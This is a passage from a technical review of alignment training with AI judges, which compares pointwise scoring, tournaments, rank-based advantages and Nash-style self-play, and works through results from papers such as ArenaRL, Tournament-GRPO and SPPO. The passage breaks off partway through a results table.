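In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the judge reads the company's safety rules and grades answers against them. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant rules in the prompt, has the model reason about them and answer, and uses the judge to filter out poor examples. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, it runs reinforcement learning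 with rewards from the same judge, which still has access to the rules.

Constitutional AI used its principles to produce training data but did not teach the policy the text of those principles. OpenAI teaches the policy the text of its rules, so that it can reason about a rule when a new case comes up. People write the rules but do not label any answers.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. This comparison doesn't show how much the AI judge contributed, because the models differ in too many ways and OpenAI gives no results for a version trained on human labels.

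Laboratories use such judges to train released models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, including a reinforcement learning stage in which a safety judge supplied rewards. For R1, DeepSeek used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with safe or unsafe annotations. Both examples concern safety training, where a company can write down much of what it wants, so they are weaker evidence that judges can replace people in assessing tone or taste.

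Developers can also train the judge itself by reinforcement learning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a safety and quality judge, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched a label and 0 otherwise. The judge learned to reason before deciding, without anyone having to write examples of good reasoning. But the labels were synthetic, so the judge would learn any systematic error in them and pass it on to the policy.

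### How far judges and people agree

The best AI labels in Lee and colleagues' study matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, about the same as an earlier estimate of agreement between people on that dataset (73–77%). The comparison probably favors the AI labels, because the researchers kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeler was confident, and those are presumably easier. On helpful dialogue, where they applied no such filter, the best agreement was 69.1%.

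Much newer judges do no better on a harder task. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where people submit their own data and questions, receive two full analyses from unnamed AI agents and vote for one. They had three AI judges assess 500 of the 2,038 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user's vote 66.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only one person voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

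Judges and users differed in which kinds of report they tended to choose:

| Report chosen | Users | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The one with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| The one with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| The one that took less time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| The one with more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| The one with more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |

This pattern matters more than the overall rate of agreement. If a judge reversed the human choice at random in a third of cases, an answer that 90% of people preferred would still win 63% of the time. Training would move in the right direction, but more slowly. A policy trained on these three judges' labels, however, would probably learn to run more checks and draw fewer charts than its users want, and adding more of those labels would not correct that.

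It is less clear that the users are right. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the report they considered more correct in 68–78% of these cases, and users chose it in 41%. Correctness was the judges' own opinion, so we can't conclude from these percentages that users chose badly. In one case, though, two of the judges favored a report because it correctly avoided treating a statistically insignificant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user had voted for the other report, which had better charts.

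The choice between judges and users then depends on the developer's goal. Users' votes are better evidence of which report they find useful, while a competent judge may be better at spotting a bad inference. Sun and colleagues suggest training on both, using people's preferences to assess usefulness and presentation, and judges or automatic checks to assess rigor.

The disagreements also affect which models rank highest. Rankings of the 12 models based on the judges' votes correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking based on users' votes. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because each model appears in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons.

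### Rewards without human comparisons or a judge

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, train reward models without human preference labels or an AI judge. A program takes image captions from the web and makes a small change to each, such as changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". It made 22,000 pairs of original and altered captions in ten seconds. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered copy. In two thirds of the pairs, both captions have the same length, so the model can't use length to identify the original. In the rest, the altered copy is about 5% shorter, and the trained reward models did develop a length bias, which favored longer answers at one model size and shorter ones at another.

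Li and colleagues leave a vision-language model unchanged and train only the weights that turn its internal representation of an answer into a score. The smallest version has 2,048 of these weights. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method chose the better answer on 72.4% of pairs in VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The two performed about the same on the other two benchmarks in the study.

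The method still depends on people, who wrote the captions and labelled the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to decide which layer of the model to read, a choice that made a 5.8-point difference in one test. The method also learns mainly the kinds of differences found in the altered captions. The 32-billion-parameter version was right on 81.0% of the benchmark's hallucination pairs but only 47.5% of its general pairs, slightly worse than guessing. On one of the other benchmarks, prompting the underlying model to act as a judge worked better, scoring 64.6% against the method's 59.9%.

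Benchmark scores were not a reliable guide to which reward model was most useful. Li and colleagues trained two versions on different kinds of altered captions. The two versions scored almost the same on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations on another. The researchers then trained another version on the policy's own successes and failures, as labelled by an automatic check. It did worse on VL-RewardBench than the versions it replaced, but when it picked the best of 16 captions, the hallucination rate was 5.1 points lower than with the policy's default captions. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, which may exaggerate the gain.

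There is less evidence that such a reward can train a policy. One round of DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model lowered the policy's hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0%. Randomly chosen pairs lowered it to 41.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reward.

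## The case for ranking a model's own answers in tournaments

Group-relative training depends on how the policy's answers to a prompt compare with each other, so proponents of tournaments have the judge compare them directly instead of scoring each one alone.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents this way to plan trips and write research reports. One request is for a two-day hiking trip from Chengdu for two people, with a budget of 600 yuan each and a focus on scenery and photography. The agent looks up sights, transport and routes over several steps, then writes a plan whose quality no program can check.

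### Why scores bunch together

On this account, pointwise scoring gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, some plans ignore the budget, and a judge can easily tell them from those that don't. Later, most plans are decent, and the judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Its scores also vary when it rereads the same answer. For one example prompt, Zhang and colleagues scored the same group of answers repeatedly and found that this noise was about as large as the spread between the answers.

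That leaves very little real information, because the spread of scores in a single round already includes the judge's noise. Suppose the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the judge's noise has one of 0.025. If noise and quality are independent, their variances add, so the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of about 0.017 and account for less than a third of the variance. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it still gives this group a full-sized update even though most of the variance is noise.

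Scores can also lose information by producing ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language models judged descriptions of a simulated landing craft's behavior. The stronger judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs it should have told apart were ties. When the same judge ranked the descriptions in groups, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint about trained reward models in *From Absolute to Relative*. The models' scores have no upper or lower limit and can spread so widely that the group's mean and standard deviation become unstable. The paper also reports that when a program checks the answers instead, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training, and GRPO learns little from the rest. A ranking would give the same evenly spaced rewards in all these cases.

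### Running the tournament

ArenaRL's judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, reads two answers at a time, along with the agent's reasoning and tool calls. For travel plans, it grades each answer from 0 to 10 on three criteria for the reasoning and tool calls, which count for 60% of the total, and four for the plan itself. The judge then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, as in Lee and colleagues' study, and the algorithm adds up the results.

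The judge therefore still scores each answer, but it does so while looking at both. Working has more weight than the plan, so an agent with 9 for its working and 6 for its plan gets 7.8 and beats an agent with those scores reversed, which gets 7.2.

The tournament has a seeding phase and an elimination phase. For seeding, the policy generates one answer by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, and the rest by random sampling. The judge compares each of the other answers with the greedy one, which serves as an anchor. The algorithm then sorts the group by the resulting scores, ranking the anchor by its average score.

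With eight answers, the first seed then meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on. The bracket keeps the top two seeds apart until the final. The champion ranks first, the losing finalist second, the losing semi-finalists third and fourth, and the first-round losers fifth to eighth. Scores from all the earlier comparisons decide the order of answers that lost in the same round. Without seeding, the two best answers might meet in the first round, and the loser could finish no higher than fifth.

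With eight answers, a tournament takes 14 comparisons, seven for seeding and seven for elimination. A round robin, in which every answer meets every other, takes 28. With 16 answers, the tournament takes 30 and the round robin 120. The difference matters because comparing all pairs is slow. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that comparing all pairs made training take about six times as long as pointwise scoring on the same computing resources.

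### From rank to advantage

The algorithm numbers the ranks from 0 for the champion to N − 1 for the last of N answers, and sets

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

With eight answers, the rewards fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 1/7. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.327, so the champion's group-relative advantage is (1 - 0.5) / 0.327, or 1.53.

| Place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
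| 1st | 1 | +1.53 |
| 2nd | 0.857 | +1.09 |
| 3rd | 0.714 | +0.65 |
| 4th | 0.571 | +0.22 |
| 5th | 0.429 | −0.22 |
| 6th | 0.286 | −0.65 |
| 7th | 0.143 | −1.09 |
| 8th | 0 | −1.53 |

These numbers are the same for every group of eight, however much the answers differ. Suppose seven plans are equally good and the eighth is terrible. If a pointwise judge gave the seven good plans the same score, the terrible plan would get an advantage of −2.65 and each good plan +0.38. The tournament gives the terrible plan only −1.53. It also gives three of the good plans negative advantages, which makes them less likely, and one of these is more than two thirds as large as the terrible plan's.

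Ranking also doesn't stop noise from producing full-sized updates. If the judge picked at random between eight equally good plans, one of them would still get an advantage of +1.53. Zhang and colleagues criticize GRPO for magnifying small differences, but their own method magnifies them at least as reliably. Their method can only do better if a judge orders similar answers more accurately when it sees them side by side.

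### Choosing a format

Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of the same model, each with a different tournament format for ranking groups of eight answers. They tested each version on 250 travel requests, and AI judges compared its answers with reference answers from strong proprietary models.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate on travel |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
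| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (each round pairs answers with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination came within half a point of the round robin with half as many comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues adopted it. Every format clearly beat the starting model. The order among the better formats is less certain, because a win rate of 32% on 250 requests has a standard error of about three points. Seeded elimination beat the round robin on two of the five types of request. They suggest that the anchor filters out noise, but with only 50 requests of each type, the advantage could easily be due to chance.

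Extra comparisons may help mainly on difficult prompts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a small model on chat prompts with rewards from pointwise scores, from pairwise comparisons and from judgments of three answers at once. On hard prompts, win rates rose with the number of judgments. On other prompts, win rates mostly stopped improving once the judge compared pairs.

### Travel plans and research reports

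For the main results, Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 2,600 examples for each task, then trained it with either ArenaRL or pointwise scores, using Qwen3-Max as the judge in both cases. The AI judges in the final test were Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Training | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Research prompts with a valid answer |
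|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

The research win rates cover only valid answers. Agents often filled their context window, the amount of text they can process at once, before writing a report, so GRPO's 25.2% comes from 17 reports. If missing reports counted as losses, the win rates would be roughly 64% for ArenaRL and 4% for GRPO.

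ArenaRL's win rate on travel tasks rose with the number of answers per prompt, from 20.8% with two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good answer for the policy to learn from.

Bunched scores could explain why GRPO made no progress on travel, but not why the share of valid research reports fell from 32% to 17%. A judge that scores answers one at a time should easily detect a missing report, and the gap between a missing report and a finished one should be the clearest signal in the group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pointwise rewards are prone to length bias, which could make the agents run out of space before finishing a report. The GRPO baseline may also have been poorly set up.

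The lead was smaller on writing tasks, where length limits were less of a problem. On public writing benchmarks, the model averaged 72.2 after fine-tuning, 73.6 after GRPO and 80.3 after ArenaRL. ArenaRL also improved results on Alibaba's map service, where a "core business metric" for complex travel requests rose from 69% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues do not define the metric or report a GRPO result for it.

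They also checked the AI judges against people and found 73.9% agreement on the travel and research tasks. They take this as evidence that ArenaRL did more than learn its training judge's preferences. But they don't say how many comparisons people made or who those people were, and the agreement rate doesn't show which agent's work people preferred when they disagreed with the judges. In the worst case, every disagreement would be over an ArenaRL report that the judges preferred and people rejected, and ArenaRL's win rate on research would fall from 64% to about 38%. That would still be higher than GRPO's, but a direct count of how often people preferred each agent's work would have been more useful.

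### Did the tournaments cause the gain?

ArenaRL differed from its baselines in more than the tournament. Its judge read each agent's intermediate steps as well as the final answer, while the judge for GRPO read only the answer. The final test also graded those steps, as three of its seven research criteria were about the agent's plan, its use of tools and the coverage of its searches. ArenaRL had trained on the same criteria.

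ArenaRL also led on the four criteria that concern the report itself, with an average win rate of 58% to GRPO's 21%. On the three criteria that concern the working, the rates were 73% and 30%. But feedback on the working could also have improved the reports, for example by discouraging the redundant searches that fill the context window.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, provides a partial control. It tested Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs of answers and uses each answer's win rate as its reward. In the version it tested, the judge read only the final answers.

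| Method | Judgments | What the judge read | Travel | Research | Valid research answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Pointwise scores | Final answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Pref-GRPO | All pairs | Final answer | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Seeded elimination | Answer and working | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

Switching from scores to comparisons, with the judge still reading only the answer, closed about 60% of the gap between GRPO and ArenaRL on both tasks. It also fixed nearly all of the problem with missing reports. The rest of the gap probably comes from the judge reading the working as well as the answer. The tournament format is an unlikely cause, since a round robin did at least as well when Zhang and colleagues compared formats directly.

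The ArenaFlow team also ran a test in which the judge had played no part in training and did not grade the models' working. The models trained on research tasks wrote reports for DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level research tasks from another team, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each report with a reference report. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. The order is the same as on the team's own benchmarks, where the gaps were much larger. But this test is better evidence for comparisons, because the judge had no obvious reason to favor ArenaRL.

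ArenaRL also takes fairly little extra compute. With 16 answers to each of eight prompts, it needed 240 comparisons, while comparing every pair needed 960 and GRPO needed 128 separate scores. Training took about a third longer than with GRPO, whereas comparing every pair more than doubled GRPO's training time.

### Repeating the tournament

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a simpler, unseeded tournament several times. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, writes eight research reports for each prompt. The algorithm pairs the reports at random, and a larger Qwen2.5 model picks the better one in each pair, using a rubric of five to seven items that GPT-4o wrote for that prompt. Each winner gets a point and goes on to the next round.

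After three rounds, the champion has three points, the losing finalist two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the other four reports none. The algorithm then reshuffles all eight reports, runs the tournament again and adds up the points. Finally, it rescales the totals so that the best report gets 1 and the worst 0, and gives every report in the required format an extra point.

If all the reports have the right format, a single tournament gives the champion an advantage of +2.02 and each of the four first-round losers −0.83. It therefore scores a good report that meets the best one in the first round as one of the worst. Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces the effect of luck, although more repeats did not always produce a better policy.

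One tournament takes seven judge calls, so four tournaments take 28, the same as comparing all pairs. In a second version, the judge picks two winners from each group of four and stops when two reports remain. That takes three calls per tournament, though the judge has to read four long reports in each call.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies on DeepResearch Bench. These are the scores after 1,100 training steps:

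| Reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.13 |
| One pointwise score, GRPO | 32.14 |
| A score for each rubric item, GRPO | 41.20 |
| A score for each rubric item, GDPO | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 50.57 |
| Tournament of pairs, four repeats | 55.04 |
| Tournament of fours, eight repeats | 55.09 |

The best tournament setting beat GDPO, the best baseline, by 4.4 points. But Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, with one training run each, and the scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09. Four settings did worse than GDPO, and the average was 51.8, only about a point above it. Part of the 4.4-point lead therefore probably comes from picking the best of ten runs.

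GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each part of the reward separately, also weakens the case against pointwise scoring. With GDPO, pointwise scores did as well as comparing every pair. This suggests that some of the trouble with pointwise scores comes from how GRPO combines and rescales them, which a developer can fix without a tournament. However, GDPO improved more slowly, reaching only 40.61 after 600 steps, compared with 46.25 for all pairs and 52.28 for the best tournament.

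### Testing with other judges

The Qwen2.5 model that supplied the training rewards also did this evaluation, so the policies may partly have learned its preferences. Yang and colleagues therefore had a newer model, Qwen3-30B, evaluate policies from step 600 trained on Qwen2.5's rewards.

| Method | Overall score from the new judge |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.12 |
| GRPO, a score for each rubric item | 24.22 |
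| GDPO | 33.53 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 35.50 |
| Tournament, lowest of four settings | 38.64 |
| Tournament, highest of four settings | 43.06 |

With the new judge, all four tournament settings beat every baseline, including one setting that had scored below the all-pairs method with the original judge. This is the paper's most convincing result, because picking a lucky setting cannot explain it. Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times and got very similar results, which shows that the new judge was consistent. However, they did not repeat the training, which is probably the main source of random variation. They also did not report this check for the policies from step 1,100, which produced the highest scores.

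Tournaments also worked when Qwen3-30B was used as the judge from the start of training. The best tournament setting scored 55.75, compared with 47.65 for the better of two GRPO baselines, though this comparison did not include GDPO or all pairs. On the professional version of HealthBench, the best tournament setting led only narrowly, with 52.54 against 51.69 for all pairs and 50.55 for the best pointwise method. Yang and colleagues name only Qwen models as judges for the research tests, and they report no human ratings.

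Tournaments also take more time than the number of judge calls suggests. Training took an average of 11.5 hours with pointwise scores. It took 59.7 hours with a single tournament per prompt, even though that needed one fewer judge call. Part of the difference is probably because each round has to wait for the previous one and each call involves reading more than one report. Training took 67.8 hours with three repeats and 88.6 hours when all pairs were compared.

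### Ranks without a tournament

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model that scores each answer separately, and use only the order of the scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that this suits reward models trained on pairwise labels, because these models learn which of two answers is better more reliably than how much better it is. Their method gives the best answer an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them.

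GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps. When GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers at the same point in training, GOPO's win rate was mostly between 50% and 60%.

Some of the speed may simply come from larger updates. With eight answers, GOPO's advantages are ArenaRL's multiplied by 1.31. Choi and colleagues prove that, compared with GRPO, this multiplies the variance of the random part of each update by

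4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

where G is the number of answers in the group. For eight answers the factor is 1.71. They also observe that GOPO drifts away from the starting model faster, and they connect this with its faster progress.

Niu and colleagues tested the same idea on writing and found that converting reward scores into ranks helped only a little. With two existing reward models, the conversion raised the trained policy's score on the WritingBench benchmark from 72.88 to 73.64 and from 73.12 to 74.71. The policy scored 81.33 with a new reward model that they trained to rank four answers together. Judging the answers together seems to matter much more than converting scores into ranks, although some of the gain may come from the new model's different training data.

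For mathematics and logic, they combine ranks with an automatic check:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(N / rank − 1)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and rank runs from 1 for the best answer to N for the last. If all eight answers are correct, the first gets a reward of 1.1 and the last gets 1.0, so the prompt still produces a training signal, which it would not under GRPO alone. Correct answers always rank above wrong ones. Among correct answers, much shorter ones rank higher, and the reward model orders only those of similar length.

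This would normally penalize some correct answers for finishing low in a strong group, just as ArenaRL's ranking penalizes good plans. Niu and colleagues prevent it by never letting a correct answer's advantage fall below −0.001. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 55.4% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for GRPO. On two sets of logic puzzles, it averaged 24.8%, compared with 12.5% for GRPO. The safeguard requires a program that can check whether an answer is correct, so it can't be used for travel plans or essays.

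### Rewarding the steps that won

A tournament gives one reward to all of an agent's work, including any pointless searches. ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's tournament but also has the judge identify the steps that decided each comparison. If an answer has a positive advantage, its decisive steps can receive up to twice that advantage, with more weight on steps that won later rounds. The judge also writes reusable strategies based on the winning answers. The system stores these, drops the ones that do not seem to help, and puts the three most promising into the agent's prompt for new tasks.

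Without the initial fine-tuning, ArenaFlow won 55.4% of travel comparisons and 69.1% of research comparisons, compared with 35.9% and 54.7% for ArenaRL. To check the judge's explanations, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 200 comparisons. The judge's choice of decisive steps matched theirs fairly well, scoring 79.5 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen steps.

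Most of the improvement on travel came from the stored strategies, which are written advice from past comparisons. Removing them lowered the win rate from 55.4% to 41.2%, while removing the extra reward for decisive steps, which divides the tournament reward more finely, lowered it to 48.6%.

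## The case for training against opponents

A tournament rewards an answer for beating the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Related methods treat training as a game between policies and reward the policy being trained when a judge prefers its answers to an opponent's. The opponent may be a copy of the policy, an earlier version of it or a different model.

The theoretical case for these methods starts from intransitive preferences, where a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can fit such a cycle. A reward model gives all three answers the same score if the preferences are equally strong. Uneven preferences are a worse problem, because the model then gives the highest score to an answer that loses to another in direct comparison.

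### When the top-scoring answer loses

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If a developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. These scores predict that people will prefer A to C 53% of the time, but people actually prefer C 60% of the time. Without a drift penalty, reinforcement learning would teach the policy to always give A, and a rival that always gave C would beat it.

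The winner also depends on which answers the developer compares. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the answers that the developer draws for comparison. If 60% of those answers are C, 20% are A and 20% are B, then B scores 52%, C 50% and A 48%, so the reward model now ranks B first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

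*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. A developer can start with a language model prompted to compare two answers, then train it further on human choices. Because the model makes a separate prediction for each pair, it can represent a cycle of preferences. In the ideal case, its predictions also don't depend on which answers the developer compared. With limited data they would, but Munos and colleagues expect the effect to be much smaller than for a reward model.

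### The Nash policy

A preference model gives no answer a score, so there is no highest score to aim for. Munos and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, averaged over prompts. The inner part finds the rival that π does worst against, and the outer part picks π*, the policy whose worst result is highest. If both players use π*, neither can do better by changing policy. This is a Nash equilibrium, so π* is called the Nash policy.

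No policy can guarantee itself more than 50%, since a rival could copy it and draw. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee 50%. In the cycle above, that policy gives answer A 25% of the time, B 25% and C 50%. A rival that always gives the same answer would do as follows against it:

always A: 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% + 0.50 × 40% = 50%

always B: 0.25 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.50 × 60% = 50%

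always C: 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.50 × 50% = 50%

Any other rival is a mixture of these three, so it also wins exactly half the time. A policy that gave each answer a third of the time would lose 53% of its contests against a rival that always gave A.

With three answers in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to how far the contest between the other two is from an even split. That distance is 20 points for A and B and 10 points for each of the other two pairs, so C gets twice the probability of A or B. For larger sets of answers, linear programming can find the mixture. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) does this without training the policy. It samples several answers to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare each pair, and draws the final answer from the resulting Nash mixture.

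The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the goal of training against opponents as finding a policy that no rival dominates, whereas the standard pipeline is meant to find one that maximizes a hidden utility.

The two goals can conflict even without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both others, so the Nash policy always gives A, however narrow the wins. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would rank B first, because B wins 69.5% of its contests and A wins only 51%. The Nash policy isn't obviously right here, since B nearly ties with A and beats C by a much wider margin than A does. But critics of Borda scoring, which ranks answers by their average win rate, say it favors bland answers that few people object to.

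Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that favors the Nash policy. It assumes that every rater places a hidden value between 0 and 1 on each answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a constant η. The higher η is, the more reliably raters choose the answer they value more. The theorem concerns the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the trained policy's average value. When η is large, this ratio is at most about η/2 for the Nash policy, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a lower ratio. For a policy that always gives the answer the reward model scores highest, the ratio can be about η or more.

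For η = 20, that would be roughly 10 for the Nash policy and at least 20 for the reward model. Both guarantees are weak, and typical losses are presumably much smaller. But the theorem is about how much people value the answers they get, which is closer to what a developer cares about than the number of contests won.

In practice, developers apply the usual drift penalty to both players. The game then has exactly one Nash policy, but that policy's win rate against some rivals may fall a little below 50%. All of these guarantees depend on the preference model's predictions being correct. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a four-player version of the game to protect the policy against errors in those predictions.

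### A trial on summaries

A language model has too many possible answers to compute its Nash policy directly, so Munos and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning. The policy writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the policy's answer is better, minus one half. In their main method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

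They tried several opponents on the task of summarizing Reddit posts, then had PaLM 2 Large compare the finished models.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against a standard RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend, with a weight of 1/8 on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

Training against the starting model alone gave the worst results, even in contests against it. The policy probably had little left to learn once it beat that opponent nearly every time.

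The comparison with standard RLHF is weaker evidence. The 59.8% comes from the best of six blends, and the worst won only 28.4% of its contests with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully, and they say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is better. The quality of the reward model and the preference model could also explain the difference.

### Playing against itself

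Solving a two-player game normally requires training two policies, which takes more memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough because the game is symmetrical. Two copies that start out the same and learn in the same way will stay the same, so the developer can train a single policy against its own answers. Swamy and colleagues call this method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

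An answer's reward in SPO is its win rate in a round robin of the policy's own answers, essentially the same reward as in Pref-GRPO. The game shows why this reward can handle a cycle. Suppose the policy starts by giving A, B and C equally often. If a contest between identical answers counts as a draw, A's win rate is 53.3%, C's is 50% and B's is 46.7%, so training makes A more common. Once the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, A's win rate falls to 52% and C's rises to 54%, so training now favors C most. The policy can't settle on A because C's win rate rises as A becomes more common.

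Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of all the policies from training approaches the Nash policy. After T rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. If one policy clearly beats all others, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so a developer loses little by using self-play even if the preferences turn out to have no cycles. The guarantee applies only to the average, and the final policy may still be circling around it.

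A reward model that the developer keeps retraining on the policy's latest answers should behave much like self-play preference optimization (SPO). Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their win rate against the answers in the comparison set, so fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers would give the same order as SPO. Swamy and colleagues accept that frequent retraining might reach the Nash policy on average. In theory, then, self-play is fairly close to collecting new labels during training, as defenders of human labels recommend.

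The two approaches gave different results in an experiment with three options and three groups of raters. Each group had consistent preferences, but the pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO learned the Nash mixture almost exactly, while a policy trained with a continually updated reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and each position lost to positions slightly further around a circle. The robot learned to keep moving in full circles, as the Nash policy requires.

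The other experiments also used simulated robots, and none involved a language model. When the preferences came from a hidden reward, which should suit a reward model best, SPO learned at least as well as the reward model. But when the researchers reversed some of the preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. A reward model averages out mistakes over many comparisons, which SPO does not do. This could be a serious weakness with language models, since both people and AI judges often make mistakes.

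### Self-play with language models

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a similar method with almost the same name, which they shorten to SPPO. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, estimates each one's win rate against the five. Training then aims for this change in the answer's probability:

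log(π_new(answer) / π_old(answer)) = η × (win rate − ½)

Here η is a constant that sets how far the policy should move, unrelated to the η in the theorem about raters' values. At η = 1, an answer with a 60% win rate should become about 11% more likely, and one with a 50% win rate should stay as likely as before. The experiments used η = 1,000, which would require making the 60% answer e^100 times as likely. No policy can do that, so in practice the formula determines the direction and relative strength of each change in probability. To match earlier work, the researchers trained on only the best and worst of the five answers.

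They tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with another model's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. After three rounds of training, this rate had risen from 17.1% to 28.5% for Mistral-7B and from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama-3-8B. When Mistral-7B was instead trained with repeated rounds of DPO, using the same prompts and preference model, its rate peaked at 24.2% and then fell to 22.3%.

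PairRM was trained on human preference data, so the reward still came from people's choices. No stronger model supplied answers or verdicts during training, which is a fairly good answer to the objection that AI feedback works only by copying a stronger model.

### How much do cycles matter?

These benchmark gains don't show that cycles were the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative comparison in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. Their method, INPO, is another form of self-play that requires only the winner of each pair of answers and keeps each new policy close to both the previous one and the starting model. They trained a Llama-3-8B model with INPO and with repeated DPO, using either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a pairwise preference model to pick the winners. Arena-Hard is a second, harder benchmark that also uses an AI judge.

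| Method | Source of verdicts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Repeated DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
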